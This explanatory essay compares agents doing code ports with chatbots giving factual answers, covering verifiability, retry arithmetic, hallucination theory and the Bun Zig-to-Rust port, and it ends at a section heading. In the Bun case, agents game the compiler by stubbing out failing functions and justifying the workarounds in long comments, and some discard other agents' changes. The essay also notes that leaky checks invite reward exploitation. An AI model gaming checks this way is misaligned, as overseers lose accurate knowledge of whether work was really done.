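# Checkable Tasks and Open Questions: Where Language-Model Agents Succeed and Why Their Factual Answers Still Need Checking

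## What makes a task checkable

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training, it receives a passage with the last word missing and has to supply that word, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result and picks the next action. Agents now carry out multi-step work in software development, research and banking, according to *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026).

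Software companies use agents to port, or migrate, existing programs, which means rewriting them in another programming language while keeping their behaviour. Members of the public mostly use the same models to ask questions about the world, and the replies are called informational answers here. Reports describe success with ports but errors in informational answers. A common explanation is that a computer can check a port but usually cannot check an answer. Two small tasks illustrate this explanation.

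### A date parser and a registration deadline

Programs often need to turn written dates into a standard form, and the Python library dateutil has a function for this. Given 01/05/09, it returns 5 January 2009 by default, or 1 May 2009 if the programmer has set it to put the day first. It returns a date even when the text is ambiguous, and it fills in a missing year or month from a default date.

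Suppose an agent ports this function to Rust, another programming language. The right output for 01/05/09 is whatever the old function returns under the same settings, even if a British reader would read the date the other way. The agent generates 10,000 date strings, runs both versions on each and compares the results. Engineers call this differential testing. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) notes that when two programs meant to do the same thing disagree on an input, at least one of them has a bug, while agreement only makes correctness more likely. In a port, the old program defines the correct output, so a disagreement is treated as a bug in the new one. Anyone who has both programs can run the comparison, including the agent. It is also quick. *DIFUZZI* (2026), a differential testing tool, stops by default after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds, and 10,000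 inputs should take a few minutes at most for a function this small.

Suppose that on 26 October 2026, eight days before the US midterm elections, someone asks a chatbot, "Can I still register to vote?" The answer depends first on where the person lives, since deadlines vary by state, according to the federal government's page *Voter registration deadlines* (2026). The federal Election Assistance Commission's *Voter Info* (2026) lists the rules for each state. North Dakota has no voter registration. Nevada closes registration by mail 28 days before the election but accepts online registrations up to Election Day. North Carolina's mail and online deadline is 25 days before the election, but a person who misses it may still be able to register during early voting.

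Suppose the person lives in Michigan. The deadline there for registering online or by mail was 19 October, according to Rutgers University's voting site. But according to the state's page, *Register to vote*, people can still register in person within 14 days of an election at their local clerk's office with proof of residency, and anyone in line by 8 p.m. on Election Day has the right to register. A chatbot that replies "No, the deadline was 19 October" is therefore wrong, even though the date is correct for online and mail registration. In a 2024 test that PBS reported, four out of five chatbots made a similar mistake, stating that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election.

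The person who asked can check the registration deadline with the clerk or on the state's page. The page is a good authority because, as States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) points out, the office that publishes the deadline also administers it. But checking takes a few minutes, about as long as looking up the deadline without the chatbot, and someone who already knew to look there had little need to ask. No program compares the chatbot's reply with Michigan's rules before the reader sees it. A wrong date in the port shows up as a mismatch within seconds, whereas a voter who wrongly believes that registration has closed may stay home without anyone noticing the mistake.

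### Wei's five conditions

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work. It may be a human reviewer, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a test suite, which is a collection of small programs that run the software and compare what it does with what it should do. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to carry out, and lists five conditions that make checking easy:

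1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good. A completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules or breaks them.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds. Wei's counter-example is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which anybody can propose in a moment and which would take years to test.
3. Scale: the verifier can handle many solutions at once. A website for programming exercises can run its stored tests on thousands of submitted programs, while a town clerk answers one telephone call at a time.
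4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the work closely. Comparing a final answer in a mathematics competition with the answer key comes near to this. A thin test suite, which passes many broken programs, is a noisy verifier.
5. Graded reward: solutions can rank from worse to better. If the task is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones, every valid attempt has a size, and a smaller size is better.

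The date parser does well on all five. It even has a graded score, because *DIFUZZI* reports the fraction of inputs on which two programs behave alike, and 9,940 matches out of 10,000 is better than 9,000. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have no built-in graded score and get one in a similar way, by averaging many yes-or-no results.

The registration question has an objectively true answer once the state, the date and the person's circumstances are known, and checking one reply takes minutes. Checking many replies this way is hard, but Wei argues that work done in advance can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics problem. A team that wrote down the rules of every state could grade thousands of chatbot replies against them, and auditors do something close to this. Ordinary users have no such key, and the rules change from one election to the next, so somebody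 has to keep the key up to date. Longer answers are harder still, since checking every statement in an essay can take more time than writing it.

Wei derives a "verifier's law" from the five conditions: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This claim is about training and introduces a second sense of "verifiable".

### Four properties that travel together

A port usually has four things that an informational answer usually lacks, and writers on AI use "verifiable" for each of them.

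A port comes with a nearly complete specification, the old program. Anthropic (2026) advises in its guide to code migrations that the original code is the ground truth whether or not anyone has written tests for it. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, applied this rule strictly. In one library the original C code was wrong and the Rust port happened to be right, but Hassnain still counted the difference as a defect of the port because its job was to preserve behaviour. The specification has gaps where the C language leaves the effect of an operation undefined. Inputs that trigger such operations have no correct behaviour to preserve, so Hassnain left them out. The question "Can I still register to vote?" specifies far less, since it omits the state and whether the person is a citizen, is old enough or has proof of address.

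A task can have a definite right answer but no automatic way to check it. For ports, the check is a test suite or a differential test, and it is always partial. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, so practical tools restrict what they compare, as *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) explains. Hassnain describes a ported compression program that had reportedly passed a million random inputs but produced no output for an empty file, where the original writes a short closing block. The random inputs had all been at least ten characters long. Existing tests may also need rewriting, because they often call internal parts of the old program that will not exist in the new one. Anthropic recommends rewriting them to run against both versions, then confirming that they pass on the original and fail on a deliberately broken copy.

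An agent gets feedback during the work when it can run the check itself, as often as it likes, before handing anything over. If the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rejects a file, or a test fails, the agent can work on that failure next. This sense of "checkable" matters most in Anthropic's account of why ports suit agents, which is that a model with an objective check can keep working against it for days without a person judging quality. The same check run only once, after the agent has finished, would catch bad work but wouldn't help the agent improve it. A chatbot that searches the web also gets some feedback, since it can read Michigan's page before replying, but if it misreads the page, nothing signals the error.

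The fourth property belongs to the model's past. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the attempts that score well become more likely. When an automatic check computes the score, researchers speak of a verifiable reward. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, uses the word in this sense and asks whether a model can practise a task: it must be possible to start again, to make a great many attempts, and to reward each one automatically. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project that trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, gives a minimum requirement for the check. If *R* is the check, *E*₀ the state of the computer at the start and *E*\* the state after the task has been done properly, then

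*R*(*E*₀) = 0 and *R*(*E*\*) = 1.

The check must fail an agent that has done nothing and pass one that has finished the task. A check could meet this requirement and still pass a lot of bad work, so the project also tests whether each check matches its instruction.

A model may be trained on tasks that have a check and later used on a task that doesn't. *Rethinking Verifiability* illustrates this with competition mathematics. During training, the developers have the answer key and can score every attempt. When someone gives the finished model a new problem, there is no key, and checking a solution may be nearly as hard as finding one. The same can be true of factual questions. A developer can train a model on quiz questions with stored answers, but those answers don't help a person who has a new question.

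In an ordinary port all four properties are present together, so a successful port is weak evidence about which of them mattered.

### Degrees of checkability

Most tasks lie somewhere between the date parser and a matter of taste. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a way to measure where, based on how far the input settles the right output. Let *X* be the input, such as the user's question, and *Y* the right output. *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone has seen the input, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the part of that uncertainty which the input removes. The reliability ceiling of the task is the ratio

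*R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *H*(*Y*),

and Majumdar proves that no model can exceed it, whatever its size. The shortfall has two parts:

1 − *R*\* = δ<sub>r</sub> + δ<sub>u</sub>.

The first part, δ<sub>r</sub>, comes from information that exists but is missing from the input. The second, δ<sub>u</sub>, comes from matters that have no fixed answer. Suppose, for example, that four replies to the registration question are equally likely to be right, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the wording and date of the question rule out two of them, the input has removed 1 of the 2 bits, and *R*\* is 0.5. If the name of the state then identifies the right reply, δ<sub>r</sub> is 0.5 and δ<sub>u</sub> is zero, and the chatbot can remove the remaining uncertainty by asking where the person lives.

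Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable when both parts are zero, and puts arithmetic and completely specified code in this class. Factual questions and medical diagnosis are "ideally verifiable", because more context could in principle settle them. Creative writing and open-ended advice are unverifiable. "What is the capital of Australia?" is a factual question that anyone can look up in seconds. The answer to "Is this treatment right for me?" depends partly on the diagnosis, which further tests might settle, and partly on how much discomfort the patient will accept for a given chance of benefit, so two well-informed patients with the same illness could reasonably choose differently.

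This scale measures whether a right answer exists and is fixed, but not how hard it is to recognise, which was Wei's concern. For example, two versions of a large program may have a definite relation to each other that nobody can fully establish. A single task also often has some requirements that are checkable and some that aren't. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* calls much of the work that agents do "semi-verifiable", because a program can check some of the requirements but others need judgment. This is also true of a port, where a test can compare outputs, but whether the next programmer will find the new code readable is a matter of opinion.

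### The claim in three parts

The common explanation combines three claims, and each could fail without the others.

Anthropic reports that in a single month its developers used agents to port ten software packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. This is evidence that agents succeed at ports, but it comes from a company describing its own product. How far the result holds elsewhere also depends on what counts as success, since a port can pass its tests and still behave differently from the original.

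The second is that informational answers are unreliable. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz (2026) considers this too well known to need a citation. Lefkowitz points to the notices in which chatbot makers tell users to double-check answers, and complains that the products provide no tools for doing so. Measurements vary more. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate, while States United found no factual errors in its second round of tests early in the year, though many of the answers were incomplete. The error rate depends on the product and the question, and "unreliable" needs a more exact meaning than "sometimes wrong".

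The third claim is that checkability explains the difference. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and Karpathy attributes the unevenness of AI progress to what models can practise. Other explanations also fit this pattern. An agent porting a program can read all of the old code and may work for days, while a chatbot often has one line of text and replies in seconds. The old program also stays the same unless its owners change it, while election rules change. If differences like these explain most of the gap, giving a chatbot an automatic check on its facts would help only a little. If the check matters most, agents should do markedly worse at ports when they have no tests to run, and factual answers should improve once something can reject the wrong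 ones.

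## Theory: what a reliable check adds and why models guess at facts

A check can improve an agent's work by rejecting bad attempts during the task or, earlier, by supplying the reward in training. These effects may explain why agents do well at ports, but they don't help much with a fact that the model never learned and cannot look up. A separate body of theory explains why models tend to guess at such facts.

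### Retrying until a check accepts

Suppose an agent attempts a task, submits the result to a verifier and starts afresh whenever the verifier rejects it. Each attempt is right with probability *p*. The verifier never rejects right work, but it passes a share *f* of wrong work, which is its false-accept rate. An attempt can end in three ways:

- right and accepted, with probability *p*
- wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − *p*)*f*
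- wrong and rejected, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), after which the agent tries again

The agent delivers the first result that the verifier accepts, so the probability that delivered work is right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For an agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts, the formula gives these values:

| False-accept rate *f* | Average number of attempts | Share of accepted work that is right |
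|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 46% |
| 1 | 1 | 30% |

With *f* = 0.01, for example, the calculation is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01), or 98%. A verifier with *f* = 1 accepts everything and adds nothing, like a reader who trusts a chatbot's answer without checking it.

More retries cannot raise these figures. When *f* is 0.5, the verifier accepts the first attempt 65% of the time and at least one of the first five 99.5% of the time. Retrying therefore makes the agent more likely to deliver a result, and the share of tasks with a right result rises from 30% to 46%. It rises no further because, at every attempt, the verifier accepts 30 right results for every 35 wrong ones. Only a stricter check or a better agent changes that ratio. For 99% of this agent's accepted results to be right, the check could pass no more than about one in 230 wrong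 results.

A better agent can also make a poor check look reliable. If *p* is 0.9, about 95% of accepted work is correct even when the verifier passes half of all wrong work. To match that, the weaker agent would need a check that passes only about 2% of wrong work. A high success rate on ports therefore doesn't prove that the tests were good.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small Python exercises. They used the few tests that came with each exercise as the verifier, then judged whether the accepted programs were correct using a larger set that other researchers had since developed. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed because the original tests contained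 only whole numbers.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, as the formula predicts for a lower *p*. Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, however often they retried. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. The wrong programs that passed were also harder to read, for instance because they ignored instructions about naming variables. All of these models are old now, but the ceiling applies to newer models too.

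A proof checker, by contrast, accepts only valid proofs, so *f* is zero and an agent can keep trying until its budget runs out without any loss of quality. Stroebl and colleagues class test suites and language-model judges as imperfect verifiers, with *f* above zero.

### When tasks differ and errors repeat

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard and every attempt is independent. Stroebl and colleagues also built a model in which tasks differ in difficulty, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.87 per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The verifier accepts a quarter of incorrect attempts.

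With these figures, 84% of the results accepted at the first attempt are right. This share falls to 58% at the second attempt and 42% at the third, because the agent finishes most of the easy tasks at the first attempt and 83% of the tasks that go to a second are hard. If a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts. With unlimited attempts it would get 72% of tasks right, whereas the simple formula, applied to the average success rate, gives 84%. The experiments on HumanEval gave similar results. When the researchers assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

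An agent that misreads a task may also make the same mistake on every attempt, and a test suite with fixed inputs will then either catch the mistake every time or miss it every time. If the suite catches it, the agent never finishes, and the engineers can at least see that. If the suite misses it, the agent delivers the mistake on the first attempt and never retries. The ported compression program that failed on an empty file is an example of a missed mistake. A million random inputs of ten characters or more could not expose that fault, but one empty file would have.

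An agent that reads the failing test before it tries again should do better than these calculations suggest, because its chance of success rises with each attempt. But faults that the test suite misses stay in the program, because the agent gets no feedback on them.

### Training with verifiable rewards

A check can also raise *p* itself, if developers use it in training. In outline, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works like this:

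1. The developers collect tasks that have an automatic check, such as programming exercises with tests or mathematics problems with stored answers.
2. The model makes several attempts at a task. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The check gives each attempt a score, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The training program compares each score with the average for that task. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts above the average become more probable and attempts below it less probable.
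5. The adjusted model moves on to the next task, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so the two that passed score 0.75 above it and the six that failed score 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. This is one reason a graded score helps with hard tasks, since it can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt even when both fail.

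In a simpler method, developers keep the attempts that pass and train the model to imitate them. By the retry formula, 54% of the examples they keep are wrong when *p* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.5. Stroebl and colleagues expect this to hold back models trained on them, and warn that a model trained with a leaky check may learn to exploit the leaks. In reinforcement learning, a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a right one, so the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever got it past the tests. Blind retrying does not have this effect because it does not change the model.

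An agent trained in this way keeps its higher *p* when it later works on a program without tests. A successful port without tests would therefore be evidence that the agent did not need a check while it worked, but checks in training could still have made it good at porting.

### Verifier's law and the objection to it

The verifier's law generalises from this kind of training. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei reasons that fast, accurate checks allow many adjustments to a neural network, each carrying a lot of information. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions by a refined form of guess-and-check and has produced several new mathematical results. It works on one problem at a time, so a solution doesn't need to help it solve others.

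Wei also points to the history of AI benchmarks, most of which were easy to check and have since been solved. This is weak evidence for the law because, as Wei acknowledges, benchmarks that are hard to check seldom become popular, so there are few to compare against. The law also does not put every factual question out of reach. Wei cites BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that are easier to check than to answer. Finding an answer may require visiting hundreds of websites, but a direct search can often show quickly whether a proposed answer fits the conditions in the question.

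The law would matter less if few tasks were easier to check than to do. People sometimes cite P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science, to argue that most tasks are easier to check. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the conjecture implies that some of these problems are hard to solve. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that this comparison covers only problems already selected for being easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than doing. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

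One commenter replied that people who delegate work don't have to judge arbitrary programs. If a client can't tell whether a contractor's program halts, the client can send it back and ask for a plainer one. Another commenter would have the contractor also supply a proof, so that the client only has to check the proof. A third gave the example of the product of two large primes, which is easy to make. Confirming from the number alone that it has exactly two prime factors is very hard, but the check is quick if the maker also hands over the primes.

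The reply is persuasive where the person asking can insist on work they can check. An engineer can tell an agent to port a program one file at a time, so that each new file can be compared with its counterpart in the original. A voter can ask a chatbot for a link to the state's page and the sentence that supports the answer, and then has to open the page but not search for it.

A further comment points out that sending work back is less effective against somebody who is trying to hide a fault, because the check then has to hold for every possible input. The commenter who had defended delegation answered that a fault is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Another participant objected that confirming a fault is much easier than confirming that no faults remain. Likewise, in differential testing, a mismatch reveals a fault but agreement does not rule one out. A later post,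 *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, explains that the dispute matters because, if checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate almost any kind of work.

### Why a model trained on text makes factual errors

Retries and rewards both depend on a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they prove that a model that cannot tell right from wrong for some kind of statement will produce errors of that kind after ordinary training on text. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

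The proof concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers call the result a base model. Divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. The base model assigns each statement a probability and generates it with that probability. Let *G* be the probability that a generated statement is an error.

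Now use the same model as a judge. Half of the statements it has to judge are valid ones, drawn with the frequencies of the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Let *M* be the share of statements that the model misjudges in this test. The theorem states that

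*G* ≥ 2*M* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is by comparing the total probability it gives to the statements it classifies as valid with their actual share. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, whose average forecast of rain should, at a minimum, match how often it rains. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the model's total were too high or too low, scaling it down or up would improve the predictions, and training keeps making such improvements.

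The proof looks at the two ways in which the judge can go wrong:

- It may pass an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the judge passes it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is twice as much. Errors that the judge passes therefore count at least double in *G*.
- It may reject a valid statement. The model gives each such statement a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they receive at most |*V*|/|*E*|, even if they are common in real text. A calibrated model still has to give the statements it rejects, taken together, the share that they have in real text. Valid statements use up very little of that share, and errors take the rest.

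If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no basis for favoring one date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so *M* is 0.5. The model is calibrated in the required sense, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives *G* ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The true error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

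The theorem has to allow for models that never make an error. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, gives the example of a model that always outputs "I don't know", which makes no errors because it has not learned to predict text. When used to classify statements as valid or invalid, it rejects almost every valid one, so 2*M* is close to 1. But it is also badly calibrated, with δ close to 1, so the bound falls to about zero.

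### Facts seen once, and patterns seen everywhere

A second theorem puts a number on the errors to expect for arbitrary facts. In this setting every question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The training text contains *N* examples. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the text, divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

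*sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of facts that a model has seen only once can be used to estimate how many it has not seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them from species that occur only once in the notebook, can expect about one in five of the next birds to belong to a new species. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably never appear, and a calibrated base model spreads its answers about those over all the possible dates.

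The correction terms matter for small collections. With *sr* at 20%, 100 million birthday examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 18%. With one million examples it is about 8%, and with ten thousand it is below zero, so it gives no information. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate only slightly above *sr* when *N* is large, so the bound is close to the best possible. They report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

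Regular patterns escape the bound because a few rules cover an unlimited number of cases. Every correctly closed bracket in the training text is evidence about where brackets belong in sentences and programs the model has never seen, but one person's birthday is no evidence about anyone else's. Learning theory describes this difference using the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Horokh and Rizzo note that it is lower for grammar than for birthdays, where it grows with the number of people. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the analogy of pet photographs. With enough labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures would teach it to identify a pet's birthday.

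Frequency matters as well as regularity. No rule connects Australia with Canberra, but models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats such facts so often.

This helps to explain why a model can write correct Rust and still invent a date. The grammar of a programming language is regular and appears in millions of files. Programming also has arbitrary facts, such as the exact name of a function in a little-used library, and a model may well guess at those. But the Rust compiler rejects a call to a function that doesn't exist, so such guesses seldom remain in a finished port.

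The singleton rate doesn't account for every factual error. Writers usually mention a book or article in several places, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a neural network stores such details less well than a database does. They explain letter-counting mistakes similarly. A model receives text in chunks of several letters, and DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when the researchers asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. A related model that spelled out the word first counted correctly.

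### What the theorems leave open

Several of the assumptions are unrealistic, though most make the result more conservative. Real training text contains mistakes, which a model may repeat, and most facts can be written in more than one way. The version of the theorem for questions and answers also assumes that the training text contains the same kind of dialogues the model will later be given. Kalai and colleagues expect the real error rate to be higher than the bound in each of these cases.

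The assumption that the model is calibrated limits the result more. Only base models have a strong reason to be calibrated, and the public uses models that have had further training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theorem therefore does not prove that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never would, because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

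A model that can search can open Michigan's page instead of recalling the registration deadline, so how often the deadline appeared in its training text matters much less. If the model reads the page correctly, the page is an outside source of truth, as the old program is in a port.

The registration question falls outside the theorems for two other reasons. The answer depends on where the person lives, and Kalai and colleagues exclude questions whose right answer depends on something the user has not mentioned. The answer also changes over time, while the theorems assume that a valid statement stays valid, so they do not cover a deadline that was right at the last election and is wrong now. Audits of chatbots count outdated answers as errors, and those errors need a different explanation.

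### How accuracy scores reward guessing

A model's output often shows signs that it doesn't know an answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong, even though they had told it to answer only if it knew. Further training could in principle teach a model to abstain in such cases. The researchers argue that models abstain too rarely because developers judge them by scores that count abstaining as failure.

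Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability *q* of being right, a guess earns *q* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores better whenever *q* is above zero. For an unknown birthday, *q* is 1/365. On a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses would get about three right and 997 wrong, and would still rank above a model that always abstains, which would score zero.

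A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. The average score for answering is then

*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*,

which is positive only when *q* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence *t*, the examiner sets the penalty at

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. With the threshold at 0.75, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The right threshold depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. They therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so the model can take it into account.

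Their survey of ten influential benchmarks found nine that gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its grading instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while the newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

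This proof is about scores, and developers may have other aims. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of these questions and had lower accuracy than its predecessor, so the incentive to guess is not overwhelming. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from benchmark scores and how much comes from other parts of their training.

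SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks in the survey, tests models on repairing faults in real software and gives credit only if the repair passes the tests. Like the factual benchmarks, it rewards guessing, but guessing is sensible for an agent that can run good tests. If each attempted repair has a 30% chance of being right and the tests have a false-accept rate of 1%, an agent that keeps trying until a repair passes will end up with a right one 98% of the time. When a chatbot gives a date with the same 30% chance of being right, a reader who doesn't check it will be left with a wrong date 70% of the time.

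## Case reports of large code ports done by agents

If the theory is right, an agent that can run strict tests on its work should produce good ports even when many of its first attempts are wrong. One of the most detailed public accounts of such a port concerns Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at once to rewrite Bun from Zig, a smaller and newer language, into Rust. The port took 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that Sumner now works there, and that he used a pre-release Anthropic model for much of the work.

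### Why Bun changed languages

Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on it. In Zig, programmers must specify when to free each piece of memory after use. JavaScript does this automatically, and Bun has to combine the two. If a program never frees some of its memory, it uses more and more over time, which is called a leak. If it uses memory it has already freed, it may crash. Most of the recent bug fixes Sumner lists were for these kinds of errors. The team was already running its tests with a tool that detects memory errors and feeding Bun random inputs around the clock.

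Sumner considered a strict style guide, special memory-handling types in Zig, and a move to C++. All of these would still have relied on people to notice mistakes. Rust's compiler inserts the clean-up code itself and rejects many of these mistakes, so people and agents learn of them before the program runs.

The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it by hand, with no time for other improvements, and thinks the team would never have done it.

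Bun's test suite made a faster port possible. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and Bun runs them. They don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the team could use them unchanged on the new version. On Linux, the suite has about 60,000 tests, which make 1.39 million checks.

### From rulebook to working program

Sumner wanted a literal translation that kept the old structure and left improvements for later. He began by talking with Claude for about three hours, which produced a rulebook for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. Other agents then worked out how long each item in the program's data structures had to stay in memory, because Rust code has to make this explicit. Two more agents reviewed each proposal, and Sumner read the results.

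The agents tried the rules on three of the 1,448 files. According to Anthropic's migration guide, one agent translated the files by following the rules, another translated them the way an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third compared the two versions and drafted new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole program.

For the full translation, one agent wrote each file, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught a mistake in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code called a library to close a connection a moment later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and freed it a second time.

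Two minutes into the full run, the agents started interfering with one another. They shared copies of the code, and some used version-control commands that set aside or discarded other agents' changes. Sumner stopped the run and told the agents not to use those commands or the compiler, which was slow. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet.

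Sumner also wanted to divide the program into about 100 units that could compile separately. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's history, describes a 175-line program that an agent wrote to sort these units by their dependencies. Once agents had removed the circular dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. This number is not a fair measure of how well the agents could translate, because they had worked without a compiler and some of the errors came from the new structure. But two other agents had already reviewed every line, which suggests that their review was no substitute for a compiler.

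Sixty-four agents worked through the list of errors in parallel. They had been told to make the code compile, and at first many did so by replacing failing functions with empty ones. This was test gaming, since it satisfied the compiler without doing the work. The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

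The agents next had to get the program to start and run a single test, after which they could use the whole suite. They ran the tests in batches. For each failure, one agent proposed a fix, two reviewed it and another applied the result. On the first full run on the team's test servers, 972 of about 4,200 test files failed. Two days later 23 were still failing, and after another day and a half every test passed on Linux. On 14 May the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that the team tests, and the team had not skipped or deleted any tests. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the port into the main version of Bun.

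For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents' output for problems and usually responded to them by changing the agents' instructions, leaving the code to the agents. The model use before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at list prices and included 690 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. The port added about a million lines, so the agents produced nearly 700 tokens for each line in the final change. A line of code usually takes ten or twenty tokens, so nearly all of the output went into other work, such as reasoning, review and code that the agents later replaced.

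### What the tests missed

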